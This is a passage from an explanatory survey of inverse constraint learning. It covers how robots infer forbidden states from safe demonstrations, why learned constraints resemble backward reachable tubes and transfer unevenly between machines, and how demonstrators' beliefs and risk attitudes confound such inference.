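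Better-chosen demonstrations can reduce uncertainty about which states are forbidden. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes a program that searches for demonstrations likely to be informative about the constraint. If the forbidden area is a pond, for example, the demonstrator might start on one bank with a goal directly opposite.

### Learning from several tasks

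A household robot may have to fetch a cup or clear the table, and it should not break a plate during either task. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) use the constraints that tasks share to distinguish states that are forbidden from those that were just not on the demonstrator's route.

They set up the learning as a game between two players, both parts of the program. The policy player looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward under the current constraint. The constraint player then looks for a new constraint that penalises this behaviour as much as possible compared with the demonstrator's. In symbols, the game is

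max over c, λ  min over π  [ J(demonstrator, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc) ]

Here π is the policy player's behaviour, r is the reward, c is the penalty the constraint assigns to each state and action, and λ is the weight of that penalty. J is a behaviour's expected total score.

Suppose the policy player finds that the quickest way to the cup is through a stack of plates. The demonstrator went round the plates, so the constraint player can separate the two behaviours by penalising contact with them. The policy player then tries the next-quickest route. If the demonstrator also avoided that one, the constraint player penalises it too. The game continues until the policy player can no longer gain much by behaving differently from the demonstrator.

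Kim and colleagues prove that after enough rounds, one of the constraints will let the robot earn at least as much reward as the demonstrator while being almost as safe. The true constraint must be among the candidates, but the program doesn't have to find it. The guarantee covers only the task in the demonstrations. The policy player usually explores a little at random, so it eventually visits every reachable state. The constraint player can then gain by forbidding every state that the demonstrator did not visit, which would leave the robot able to fetch the cup and do nothing else.

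In the version for several tasks, each task has its own policy player, but all of them share one constraint. If the demonstrator crosses a spot while clearing the table, the constraint player therefore has less to gain by forbidding that spot. In the worked example, the chance that the cell held a hazard was 18% after one detour on a route of equal length. Suppose that on a second task, going through the cell would save four steps, with β = 1. The chance rises to 93% if the demonstrator detours again and falls to zero if the demonstrator walks through the cell.

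The main test was a maze for a simulated four-legged robot, with ten tasks that had different starting points and destinations. The robot could pass through the walls, but each step inside one counted as a violation. After learning from one task, the program inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning a separate constraint for each task and then combining the ten also failed. When the program learned one constraint from all ten tasks together, it roughly recovered the maze.

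Recovering a constraint exactly would take a much wider variety of demonstrators. According to Kim and colleagues, it would be enough to have as many different demonstrators as there are combinations of state and action, which is 648 for a nine-by-nine grid with eight possible moves. They argue that exact recovery is unnecessary if future tasks resemble the demonstrated ones, because the robot will then have little reason to visit the states where the inferred constraint is wrong.

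Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, build on this method to train a safety filter, a program that changes a robot's planned action only when it would lead to danger. They point out another source of excessive caution, which is the assumption that the demonstrator follows a known controller except where safety requires otherwise. If the demonstrator departs from that controller for any other reason, the filter will forbid safe states that the controller would have visited.

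### Imagined shortcuts as evidence of danger

The policy player in Kim and colleagues' game has to try out paths to find better-rewarded ones, which on a real robot could cause the accidents that the demonstrations were meant to prevent. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) introduced Counterfactual KKT, which tries out the paths in a model learned from the safe demonstrations.

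KKT stands for Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, three mathematicians who worked out conditions that the best solution to a constrained problem normally has to meet. A robot on a straight track shows how these conditions can reveal a constraint. Let its reward be r(x) = −(x − 5)², so that it does best five metres along the track, and suppose the demonstrator stops at three metres. If the constraint has the form c(x) ≤ 0, the conditions at the stopping point are

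−r′(x) + λc′(x) = 0,  λ ≥ 0,  λc(x) = 0

At three metres the reward is still rising by 4 per metre, so a constraint must be stopping the demonstrator from going further. If the constraint is a barrier at an unknown position b, then c(x) = x − b, and the conditions give λ = 4. Because λ is not zero, c(3) must be zero, so the barrier is at exactly three metres. If the demonstrator had stopped at five metres, where the reward stops rising, λ would be zero and the barrier could be anywhere at or beyond five metres.

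When engineers know the form of a constraint and lack only one number, a single demonstration can be enough to estimate that number. Zhang and colleagues gave a program one demonstration by a simulated two-legged runner that had to stay above a position of −3, and the program estimated the limit as −2.98. For a simulated four-legged robot with the same limit, the estimate was −2.05, which would rule out about a third of the permitted ground behind the starting line.

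The shape of the constraint is often unknown. In that case, a neural network assigns each state a number, and a positive number means the state is forbidden. Counterfactual KKT trains this network in three stages.

First, the program learns the dynamics from the demonstrations by predicting the next state from the current state and action. Its predictions are likely to be less accurate far from the demonstrations, so it works only with paths near them.

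The method then adjusts the network so that the demonstrations come as close as possible to satisfying the optimality conditions. This makes the network less likely to classify demonstrated states as forbidden, or to place them all far from danger. The conditions properly apply to a whole path, but training on whole paths was numerically unstable, so Zhang and colleagues apply a simplified form to one step at a time.

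Finally, the program looks for shortcuts. It takes 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration, makes 64 random variations of the actions, and uses the learned dynamics to predict where each would lead. It scores each predicted path by its reward plus an estimate of the reward still available from the state where it ends. Without that estimate, a burst of speed that ended in a fall could score as an improvement. If a predicted path scores higher than the demonstrator's actions do in the same model, the program trains the network to give the states on that path a positive average.

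Zhang and colleagues prove that a path earning more reward than the demonstrator's must violate the constraint at some point if the demonstrator is perfectly optimal and both the dynamics and the estimate of later reward are exact. If the path were safe, the demonstrator could have earned more by taking it.

Real demonstrators and learned models do not meet these assumptions, so Zhang and colleagues checked the imagined paths against the true constraints in five simulated tasks. Depending on the task, 92% to 100% of the selected paths contained a real violation. The proof does not establish where on the path the violation occurs. In the task with the two-legged runner, none of the selected paths violated the constraint after one step, but 83% were violating it by the last step. Averaging over the path therefore pushes the network somewhat toward forbidding safe states.

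### Results against other offline methods

The main competing method was ICSDICE (2024), which also works offline, learning from fixed records without new trials. ICSDICE needs a second set of records from behaviour that may have been unsafe, while Counterfactual KKT learns the constraint from safe demonstrations alone.

Zhang and colleagues compared three programs in four simulated mazes. They scored each program's map by dividing the area that both it and the true map marked as forbidden by the area that either marked, so a perfect map scores 1. Counterfactual KKT averaged 0.71, ICSDICE 0.43 and SMODICE, an imitation program that they adapted for the comparison, 0.38. For every program, they marked as forbidden the 15% of the maze that it rated most dangerous. The comparison therefore tests whether a program can rank places by danger, but not whether it can find the boundary of the forbidden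 area.

The other tests used simulated robots with legs. The table gives the average number of steps out of 1,000 in which the trained robot broke the true constraint.

| Robot | What the constraint forbids | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged "ant" | Moving forward faster than 0.5 | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Four-legged "ant" | Turning its joints too fast | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| One-legged "hopper" | Bending its foot too far | 110.6 | 17.6 |
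| Two-legged "cheetah" | Going back beyond −3 | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Two-legged "walker" | Moving forward faster than 1 | 170.1 | 74.3 |

Counterfactual KKT had fewer violations on all five tasks, although the difference for the cheetah is small compared with the variation between the ten training runs. SMODICE had even fewer violations on the walker (37.6) but earned much less reward. All the programs also used the records of possibly unsafe behaviour in the last step, when they trained the robot to act within the constraint, so the results do not show that safe data alone would be enough for the whole process.

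Zhang and colleagues also tested each source of evidence on its own. With only the imagined paths, the network classified every state in the test records as forbidden on all five tasks. With only the optimality conditions, it classified too many states as safe on four of the five. Using both brought the results closer to the truth, but the network still classified too few states as safe on every task. For the hopper, it classified 24% of the recorded steps as safe, when 45% were.

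A robot with few violations does not necessarily have a good map, since an overly strict map can prevent violations by keeping the robot away from safe states as well. The network's score for telling safe states from forbidden ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was only 0.60 for the hopper, yet the hopper's violations fell by 84% compared with ICSDICE. For the cheetah, the score was 0.99, but violations fell by only 35%.

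The method also depends heavily on knowing the reward. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a learned approximation, violations rose from 15 to 89 steps for the ant with limited joint speed, and from 54 to 134 for the cheetah. Training the approximation to match the slope of the true reward lowered violations to 51 steps for the cheetah, but only to 67 for the ant. An engineer who did not know the reward could not use this fix, because the slope would be unknown too.

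The demonstrators in these tests were programs that obeyed the true constraint, so they could not overlook a hazard or avoid an imaginary one. In the mazes, a route-finding program planned the demonstrations on the correct map. Kim and colleagues trained their demonstrators with the true constraint, and Yang and Sibai generated theirs from the true safety function.

### Avoiding unfamiliar states instead

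Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, used human demonstrators. Their program, SafeQIL, does not try to find the constraint. It estimates the probability p that a state belongs among the ones the demonstrators visited, and uses this as a measure of how safe the state is. The robot then learns from a mixed reward:

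R = p × r + (1 − p) × log p

If the task reward r is 1, the robot receives 0.89 in a familiar state (p = 0.9) and −1.97 in an unfamiliar one (p = 0.1). Entering an unfamiliar state lowers the reward, but returning to familiar ones restores it, so the robot can learn to recover from a mistake.

A very large task reward could still lead the robot into unfamiliar states. SafeQIL therefore also penalizes the robot when it estimates a higher total reward for an unfamiliar state than for the most similar state in the demonstrations. Because SafeQIL uses penalties rather than a ban, it does not produce a constraint that engineers could inspect or give to another robot.

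SafeQIL also treats an unfamiliar state as dangerous whether or not the demonstrator gave up any reward by avoiding it. In the worked example, it would treat the unvisited cell the same way whether that cell was a shortcut or a long way round. Unlike Counterfactual KKT, SafeQIL keeps acting in the simulator while it learns, so a real robot trained this way could have accidents during training.

For each of four simulated tasks, Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 demonstrations by a person using a keyboard. They compared SafeQIL with three other programs that learned from the same demonstrations. The first, from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), extends Scobee and Sastry's approach with a learned constraint function. The second, VICRL, from *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimates a range of possible constraints instead of one. The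 third only imitates the demonstrators.

The table shows the average safety cost, which counts against the robot, with the average task reward in brackets.

| Task | Reward only, no demonstrations | SafeQIL | VICRL | Imitation | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 49 (27.5) | 34 (5.3) | 63 (21.9) | 45 (7.2) | 0 (11.4) |
| Circle within boundaries | 392 (58.8) | 29 (27.1) | 5 (26.3) | 34 (11.9) | 0 (24.3) |
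| Press buttons | 299 (19.5) | 70 (−3.8) | 35 (−14.1) | 98 (0.1) | 0 (14.1) |
| Push an object | 245 (1.5) | 57 (−0.6) | 56 (−9.1) | 88 (0.8) | 0 (7.5) |

SafeQIL had a lower safety cost than the program from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* on every task, under both settings that Papadopoulos and Vouros tried. VICRL was clearly better than SafeQIL at circling, where the constraint is a simple boundary. But on the goal task, VICRL had a higher safety cost than a program that ignored safety.

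The human demonstrators had no safety cost on any task and got more reward than SafeQIL on every task except circling. SafeQIL's reward was negative on the button-pressing and object-pushing tasks, so part of its safety on them probably came from failing to do them. The results also varied widely. The safety cost of 70 for pressing buttons has a standard deviation of 73 across three training runs.

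Most of the programs performed worse when given more demonstrations. Papadopoulos and Vouros repeated two of the tasks with 80, 160 and 320 demonstrations. On the goal task, SafeQIL's average safety cost fell from 34 to 30 when the number of demonstrations doubled from 40 to 80, but its reward also fell, and the standard deviation of the cost rose from 3 to 10. With 320 demonstrations, its safety cost in a bad run was slightly higher than that of the program that ignored safety.

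Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect that the demonstrator's habits changed between recording sessions, so that the larger sets contained different responses to nearly identical situations. They could test this by training SafeQIL on 40 demonstrations drawn from all the sessions. If they are right, SafeQIL should do worse than it did with 40 from the first session.

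## Whether a learned constraint transfers to a different machine

In most tests of inverse constraint learning, the robot that uses the constraint has the same body as the demonstrator. A different machine may need a different constraint, even if the demonstrator made no mistakes.

Suppose two cars approach a wall at 20 metres per second. One can brake at 8 metres per second squared and the other at 4, so the first needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop and the second needs 50. At that speed, a careful driver would stay at least 25 metres from the wall in the first car and at least 50 in the second. A program that learned from each driver separately would infer two different forbidden zones around the same wall.

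The failure set consists of the states in which the harm has already happened, which for both cars means having hit the wall. The backward reachable tube consists of the states from which a given machine can no longer be guaranteed to avoid the failure set. A car 40 metres from the wall and approaching it at 20 metres per second is in the tube if it has the weaker brakes, but not if it has the stronger ones.

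| Speed towards the wall | Depth of the tube, stronger brakes | Depth of the tube, weaker brakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.06 m | 0.13 m |
| 10 m/s | 6.3 m | 12.5 m |
| 20 m/s | 25 m | 50 m |
| 30 m/s | 56 m | 113 m |

### Why safe demonstrations reveal the tube

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under idealised conditions, inverse constraint learning finds the tube instead of the failure set. It starts by comparing two demonstrators with the same car and the same reward, one who has to avoid the wall and one who has to avoid the whole tube.

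1. A car that enters the tube can no longer be sure of missing the wall, so a driver who must never hit the wall has to stay out of the tube as well.
2. The wall is part of the tube, so a driver who stays out of the tube never hits the wall.
3. The two drivers therefore have exactly the same safe routes to choose from, and the same routes earn the most reward.

However many safe demonstrations a program sees, it cannot tell which of the two rules the driver was following.

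The main theorem describes what the program will learn instead. It uses Kim and colleagues' game between a policy player and a constraint player. For a single task, it assumes that:

- the demonstrator earns as much reward as possible but acts with some randomness, and so sometimes visits every state outside the tube
- the policy player starts with nothing forbidden and also acts with some randomness, and so visits every state, including those in the tube
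- the constraint player can give each state any score it likes and finds the scores that best separate the two sets of visits.

The best score for a state s is then

c(s) = log(ρ_policy(s) / ρ_demonstrator(s))

where ρ is how often each of them visits the state. If the policy player spends 2% of its time in a state and the demonstrator spends 0.5%, the score is log 4, or about 1.4. In the tube, the demonstrator's share is zero and the score is infinite. After one round of the game, the states with infinite scores are exactly the tube.

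The first assumption matters most. The program learns which states the demonstrator never visits, and these match the tube only if the demonstrator eventually goes everywhere else. With too few demonstrations, the program will also forbid safe states, as it did in Kim and colleagues' maze. It can also allow unsafe ones. Qadri and colleagues define the tube by the worst disturbance the machine might meet, such as a gust of wind. A driver who enters the tube on a calm day may get out again, and a program that learned from that drive would treat those states as safe.

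### The experiment with a simulated car

Qadri and colleagues tested the theorem on a simulated car that had to reach various goals without touching a round obstacle of radius 1. The car's state was its position and heading. It rolled forward at 0.6 unless the controls changed its speed, and a disturbance could push it by up to 0.6 along each axis. The agile version could change its speed by up to 1.5 and turn at a rate of up to 1.5. In the less agile version, both limits were 0.7.

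These settings make the two tubes very different. The agile car can reverse at 0.9, slightly faster than the strongest possible push, which is about 0.85 when the disturbance acts along both axes at once, so it can always back away from the obstacle when facing it. The less agile car can reverse at only 0.1, so if it is close to the obstacle and facing it, a strong push can drive it into the obstacle before it can turn.

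The researchers calculated each tube on a grid of eight million combinations of position and heading. The calculation assumes that the driver tries to avoid the obstacle while the disturbance pushes the car toward a collision. For each car, the researchers then trained a demonstrator that was given the obstacle's location. They recorded about 150 demonstrations with different starts and goals and ran Kim and colleagues' program on them. The program gave each state a score between −1 and 1, and the researchers counted states scoring above 0.6 as forbidden.

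The map learned from each car resembled that car's tube, and the less agile car produced the larger forbidden area. Qadri and colleagues attribute the errors to places that the demonstrations seldom reached. They also plot classification scores, but according to the caption, these compare the learned set with the true failure set, the obstacle. For the less agile car, a perfect score would therefore count against the theorem. The evidence for the theorem is mainly the visual similarity between the learned maps and the tubes, for two cars and one obstacle.

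Yang and Sibai provide some indirect support. They used learned constraints to label states as safe or unsafe, then trained safety filters on those labels for four simulated systems, including a similar car and a quadrotor. The filters performed about as well as filters trained on the true labels, which mark the tube as unsafe. Each filter controlled the same kind of machine used in the demonstrations. Learning the tube is an advantage here, because a filter given only the wall's position would still have to calculate when to brake.

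Qadri and colleagues suggest that the difference was easy to miss because earlier researchers usually tested agile systems, whose tubes are almost the same as their failure sets.

### Giving the constraint to another machine

Suppose the car with weaker brakes uses the constraint learned from the car with stronger brakes. If it checks only whether its present state is forbidden, it can keep going at 20 metres per second until it is 25 metres from the wall. Braking as hard as it can from there, it hits the wall at

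√(20² − 2 × 4 × 25) ≈ 14 metres per second

which is about 51 kilometres an hour. Qadri and colleagues did not run a transfer like this, but they predict from their maps that a less agile car using the agile car's constraint would be likely to hit the obstacle.

The car can avoid the crash by planning ahead with its own dynamics. It treats the borrowed zone as the obstacle and calculates when it must brake to stay out of that zone until it stops. It must brake at 50 metres, which is exactly its own stopping distance.

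This works for other machines too. Let F be the failure set, A(F) the agile machine's tube around it and B(F) the less agile machine's tube. If the agile machine can do everything the other can, and both face the same disturbances, then A(F) contains F and lies inside B(F). The tube that the less agile machine calculates around the borrowed zone, B(A(F)), must therefore be at least as large as B(F) and no larger than B(B(F)). But B(B(F)) is the same as B(F), because a machine that cannot be sure of avoiding its own tube cannot be sure of avoiding the obstacle. So

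B(A(F)) = B(F)

and the less agile machine ends up with the same tube as if it had known the failure set from the start.

Planning ahead cannot correct the opposite error. If the car with stronger brakes uses the other car's constraint, it has to slow to 14 metres per second by the time it is 25 metres from the wall, although 20 would be safe. The constraint does not show which forbidden states the better brakes could escape. Stopping at the wall takes only 1.25 seconds longer, but the delay can be much greater when the route passes between two obstacles. If the less agile machine's forbidden zones overlap in the gap, the more agile machine will treat the gap as closed and go round.

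Two machines can also have different strengths, such as better brakes on one and better steering on the other. The borrowed zone may then be too small in some states and too large in others. Planning ahead still keeps the learner safe if the zone covers the whole failure set, though the learner may be more cautious than necessary.

It does not help if the machines have different failure sets, as when a floor holds a person but not a heavy robot.

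*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* reports a successful transfer between simulated robots. The researchers learned a constraint from a four-legged robot, then applied it to a simpler robot and to a copy of the original with two legs disabled. Both performed about as well as expert demonstrators. Each had trained under the constraint with its own body, so it could learn to slow down or turn before reaching a forbidden state, which has much the same effect as planning ahead.

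### Attempts to recover the failure set

An agile learner that knew the failure set itself could drop the demonstrator's extra caution. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a separate constraint from each of several machines with different dynamics, then forbidding only the states that every constraint forbids.

In the wall example, this intersection is the 25-metre zone of the car with stronger brakes, so the other car adds nothing. Shrinking the zone to one metre at that speed would require a demonstrator car that could brake at 200 metres per second squared, about 20 times the acceleration of gravity. Intersection should help more when the machines have different strengths, because each may escape states that trap the others.

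Taking the intersection also makes some errors more likely. Suppose each of five learned constraints has an independent 5% chance of wrongly allowing a dangerous state. The intersection allows the state if any of them does, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. But it removes most false alarms. If each constraint has an independent 20% chance of wrongly forbidding a safe state, the chance that all five forbid it is about 1 in 3,000. Qadri and colleagues left this method for future work, and it still appears to be untested.

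They also suggest learning the constraint from features that do not depend on the machine's dynamics, such as position alone. The program could then forbid places, but not combinations of place and speed. A driver who crept up to the wall at 1 metre per second would show that the ground was safe to within a few centimetres of it, whichever car they used. Each machine could calculate its own stopping distance.

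But if every driver stayed well away from the wall, the program would still forbid too much ground. A program that recorded only the drivers' positions also could not describe a hazard that depends on speed. Drivers may take a sharp bend safely by slowing down, and the program would mark the bend as safe at any speed. Qadri and colleagues add that the new machine must be able to match the demonstrator's behaviour as measured by the chosen features.

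Some older evidence supports using features. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) tested a method that judges behaviour by features such as how often an agent enters restricted cells on a grid. During the demonstrations, 20% of the agent's actions were random, but none were when the researchers tested what it had learned. The method stayed safe, while a program that imitated the demonstrator became unsafe. However, the demonstrator had less control than the learner, which should make the learned constraint too strict. A harder test would have added randomness after the demonstrations. In *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023), a program learned to keep a certain distance from a wall and applied this to a new wall, but that test changed the surroundings instead of the machine.

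In a third approach, the observer uses knowledge of the demonstrator's dynamics to infer the obstacle's location. *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots whose safety filters follow a known rule, assuming the observer also knows what the demonstrator would have done without the filter. The direction in which the filter changes the action shows where the obstacle lies, and the filter's rule gives the distance.

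For a round obstacle, the rule uses a safety margin equal to the squared distance from the centre minus the squared radius. Suppose the radius is 1 metre and the margin may shrink by at most 20% per step. If the filter intervenes and the robot still moves half a metre straight towards the obstacle, its new distance D from the centre must satisfy

D² − 1 = 0.8 × ((D + 0.5)² − 1)

which gives about 4.45 metres. The obstacle's position does not depend on the demonstrator's abilities, so any machine could use it to plan.

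In 100 simulated runs with pairs of robots, this method found 90% of the obstacles, with an average position error of 0.001. The pairs averaged 0.1 collisions per run. Nguyen and colleagues also tried a simpler filter that checked only whether the demonstrator's next position was outside the obstacle. The method then found 19% of the obstacles, and collisions rose to an average of 5.6 per run, mainly because the demonstrator did not react until its partner had already collided.

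The method also worked on two four-legged robots joined by a rope. The front robot learned about obstacles from the rear robot's actions in time to avoid them, though the method needs to know an obstacle's size and shape in advance. The robots in each pair had the same dynamics, so this work doesn't test transfer to a different machine either. If the observer had to estimate the demonstrator's dynamics, as Zhang and colleagues' program does, errors in that estimate could carry over into the constraint.

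### How escape ability changes animals' caution

Animals with different escape abilities can also differ in how cautious they are in the same place. Bleicher, Kotler and Brown (2019) give the full results of the experiment with rodents from two continents in *Comparing Plasticity of Response to Perceived Risk*. They tested four species one at a time in the same 17-metre-square enclosure in Israel, with vipers in one half and barn owls overhead on half the nights. Each of 24 trays held 3 grams of millet.

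| Species | Average millet left |
|---|---|
| Merriam's kangaroo rat | 0.71 g |
| Allenby's gerbil | 2.02 g |
| Greater Egyptian gerbil | 2.29 g |
| Desert pocket mouse | 2.50 g |

A map based on the kangaroo rats would make the enclosure look fairly safe, while one based on the pocket mice would make it look dangerous almost everywhere. Bleicher and colleagues attribute the kangaroo rats' boldness largely to their powerful hind legs and other defences. Pocket mice normally escape by climbing into bushes, but the artificial bushes in the enclosure didn't allow this. Freymiller, Whitford and colleagues likewise note in *Springing into action* (2024) that two-legged desert rodents appear to escape snakes and owls more successfully than their four-legged neighbours.

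The deaths in the enclosure fit this explanation. Predators or natural causes killed three kangaroo rats and five pocket mice, from starting populations of 16 and 24. The shares are similar, although each kangaroo rat took nearly seven times as much millet from the trays. But the numbers are small, and the species differ in more than escape ability. Kangaroo rats weigh about twice as much as pocket mice, and pocket mice can save energy in bad conditions by entering torpor, a state of reduced activity.

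If the species at least agreed on which trays were most dangerous, an ecologist could use one species' map to rank places for another. Bleicher and colleagues report such agreement, but they give scores of 3.65 and 3.75 for a measure that cannot exceed 1, so the result needs to be recalculated.

Comparing animals of one species before and after they lose some of their ability to escape avoids many of these differences. Geese cannot fly for several weeks while they replace their wing feathers. *Limits of grazing area use by feral Greylag Geese* compared droppings at two feeding sites during and after this period in 2010, and found that the geese were less likely to graze far from open water while moulting. The researchers also measured the vegetation to check whether food could explain the pattern. Some geese may have stayed near the water for another reason, such as having goslings that could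 not yet fly.

Lizards that shed their tails to escape a predator often run more slowly afterwards. Suppose a lizard is 2 metres from its refuge and a predator approaches from the side opposite the refuge at 3 metres per second. If the lizard runs at 2 metres per second, it must flee before the predator is within 1 metre. If it loses 43% of its speed, it must flee before the predator is within about 3.3 metres. This distance has more than tripled, although the predator and the refuge are the same.

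*How to stay alive after losing your tail* (2008) found that striped plateau lizards ran 43% slower after losing their tails, and that they fled from farther away and used refuges more. *Longer Hiding Time in Refuge Implies Greater Assessed Risk* (Cooper and Wilson, 2010) found that these lizards also hid for longer after losing their tails. Reduced speed may not be the only reason for their caution, because a lizard without a tail also cannot escape by shedding it.

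*Impact of Tail Loss on the Behaviour and Locomotor Performance* (Cromie and Chapple, 2012) found that tail loss reduced sprint speed by 28% to 39% in two Australian skink species, but only at 30°C, the temperature at which the skinks performed best.

Slower animals do not always flee sooner. *At What Cost?*, a 2021 review, reports that lizards can compensate in other ways, such as staying near refuges and moving less. After losing its tail, the skink *Scincella lateralis* lets a threat come closer and relies on keeping still to avoid detection. An observer who measured only flight distance would conclude that the skink's surroundings had become safer.

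## Learning from demonstrators who are wrong about the danger

A robot can allow for a demonstrator's weaker brakes if engineers measure them, but beliefs are harder to measure. Someone who walks around part of a floor may know that it is weak, may wrongly believe that it is, or may think it is almost certainly sound but refuse to take even a tiny risk. A standard constraint-learning program assumes that demonstrators know where the hazards are, so it would tend to forbid that part of the floor in all three cases.

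Suppose that crossing the floor saves four steps, and that three people go round it for different reasons:

| Person | Believed chance of a fall | Extra steps worth walking to avoid a certain fall | Expected cost of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 10 | 9 steps |
| Ben | 9% | 100 | 9 steps |
| Cara | 0.9% | 1,000 | 9 steps |

At β = 1, the choice formula that constraint learners use gives Ana, Ben and Cara each a 99% chance of going round the floor. If the true chance of a fall is 0.9%, Cara is right, Ben overestimates it tenfold and Ana overestimates it a hundredfold. An observer could not tell which of the three was walking, however many detours round this floor they saw.

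Bayes' rule shows why. For a person's aims and beliefs together, it gives

P(aims, beliefs | actions) ∝ P(aims, beliefs) × P(actions | aims, beliefs)

The last term is the same for Ana, Ben and Cara, so the detours don't change the odds between them. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a fuller version of this formula that tracks beliefs over time, then simplifies it by assuming that the agent knows its surroundings perfectly. An observer who made that assumption here would rule out Ana and Ben from the start.

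### What behaviour alone cannot show

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a more general result. Their term "planner" means whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour, including the person's biases and false beliefs. If an observer allows any planner at all, every reward fits every pattern of behaviour, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces the behaviour the observer saw.

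Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and found that some absurd explanations are very simple. In one, the person wants nothing and follows a fixed script. Another reverses both the planner and the reward of a sensible explanation, so that a person who avoids falls becomes someone who wants to fall but always plans badly. This reversal adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so simplicity hardly helps to distinguish the reversed explanation from the sensible one.

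The result means that nobody can work out a person's aims from behaviour and a preference for simple explanations alone, even with a complete record of what the person would do in every situation. An observer may still be able to predict what the person will do next, and to infer their aims with further assumptions, such as that people usually dislike falling. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and point out that people must share some of them, since they often agree about one another's motives. The result concerns what people want, not physical facts such as the strength of a floor, which an engineer can test with a weight.

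### Inferring beliefs along with aims

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a program on the assumption that people usually choose what seems best to them but may have false beliefs or give in to temptation. For each combination of preferences, beliefs, weakness for temptation and randomness, the program calculates how likely the observed actions would be, then applies Bayes' rule.

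In one example, someone in a small grid town takes a long route to a vegetarian cafe, although a shorter one runs past a doughnut shop. An observer looking for hazards might suspect that the shorter street is dangerous, but the program also allowed for other explanations. The walker may have wanted to avoid the temptation of doughnuts, or may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed. The route suggests a strong liking for noodles if the walker thought the noodle shop was open, and is otherwise no evidence either way.

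Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain this route in their own words. The program's three most likely kinds of explanation matched theirs, and both rankings put false beliefs and ordinary preferences above temptation. In another test, 50 people saw someone choose the doughnut shop twice and the cafe once. The program calculated a 59% chance that this person preferred the cafe, and 54% of the people thought the person did, with a margin of error of 7 points. The program's judgments were somewhat like people's, but people can be wrong about each other's motives.

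In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) made the problem easier by watching people whose aims they already knew. Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land between two flags. A program tried 100 versions of the game's physics to find those in which the players' button presses would have made the most sense. The players acted as if the game ran more slowly than it did, and often crashed as though they had underestimated gravity.

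A constraint learner that treated these players as experts could have marked fatal speeds as safe. Reddy and colleagues instead used the inferred beliefs to help the players. Each time a player pressed a button, the program inferred the movement the player expected and fired the thrusters that would come closest to producing it. The players' rate of successful landings rose significantly. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

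This is indirect evidence that the program had identified the players' beliefs. Slow reactions could also make people play as if the game were slower. The help reduced the lander's average speed by 30%, which may have made landing easier whatever the players believed.

The experiment needed several landing sites because, with only one, the program could have explained every button press with a single belief, that all buttons led to the flags. It used nine, so one set of beliefs had to explain flights to nine different places.

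Reddy and colleagues also simulated a user who had mixed up the controls. Their program first learned the user's beliefs from tasks with known aims, and could then accurately infer the user's aims on a new task. A program that inferred beliefs and aims at the same time did better than chance but much worse.

Recent work has not removed this difficulty. Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of research in economics and machine learning, still lists this as a basic problem in both fields. *MA-UITD* (2026), a method for inferring what several interacting agents want, estimates the agents' beliefs before it infers their rewards, and leaves inferring both together to future work.

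Other researchers have studied people whose mistakes are small or temporary. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses demonstrators who are slightly mistaken about a task's objective, as long as a reward close to the true one would explain their behaviour. That would not cover someone who wrongly thinks a bridge is about to collapse, because they act as if crossing carried an enormous penalty. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers people who are still learning how to act well. It proves that an observer can reliably infer their preferences in some settings, but that no method can guarantee this in others.

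### Cautious people who know the odds

People may avoid a small danger even when they know exactly how small it is. According to cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics, people give rare events more weight than their probability justifies and care more about losses than about equal gains.

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, asked 30 people to imagine driving a rental car towards a yellow light. Running a red light would bring a $500 ticket, but stopping would make them late and cost them a different fine. When the light had only a 5% chance of turning red, accelerating was the better choice on average, yet most people chose to stop, even when the researchers told them the exact chance. An observer who inferred from their stopping that the light would probably turn red would have been wrong, although the drivers were not misinformed.

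Kwon and colleagues conclude that people overestimated the chance of a red light and the penalty for running it. But participants may have disliked breaking the law or imagined a crash, and the stated payoffs included neither. If so, the researchers had left out something participants cared about, and the participants were not misjudging the odds.

In a second experiment, where traffic laws could not influence people's choices, ten people built towers of cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21. People built the stable tower in 75% of trials. The usual choice formula cannot predict this at any β, because it always gives the option with the higher average reward at least a 50% chance. When the robot used prospect theory to predict which cups people would take, the human-robot teams finished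 faster. However, this required the true probabilities and rewards, and someone mapping hazards does not yet know the probabilities.

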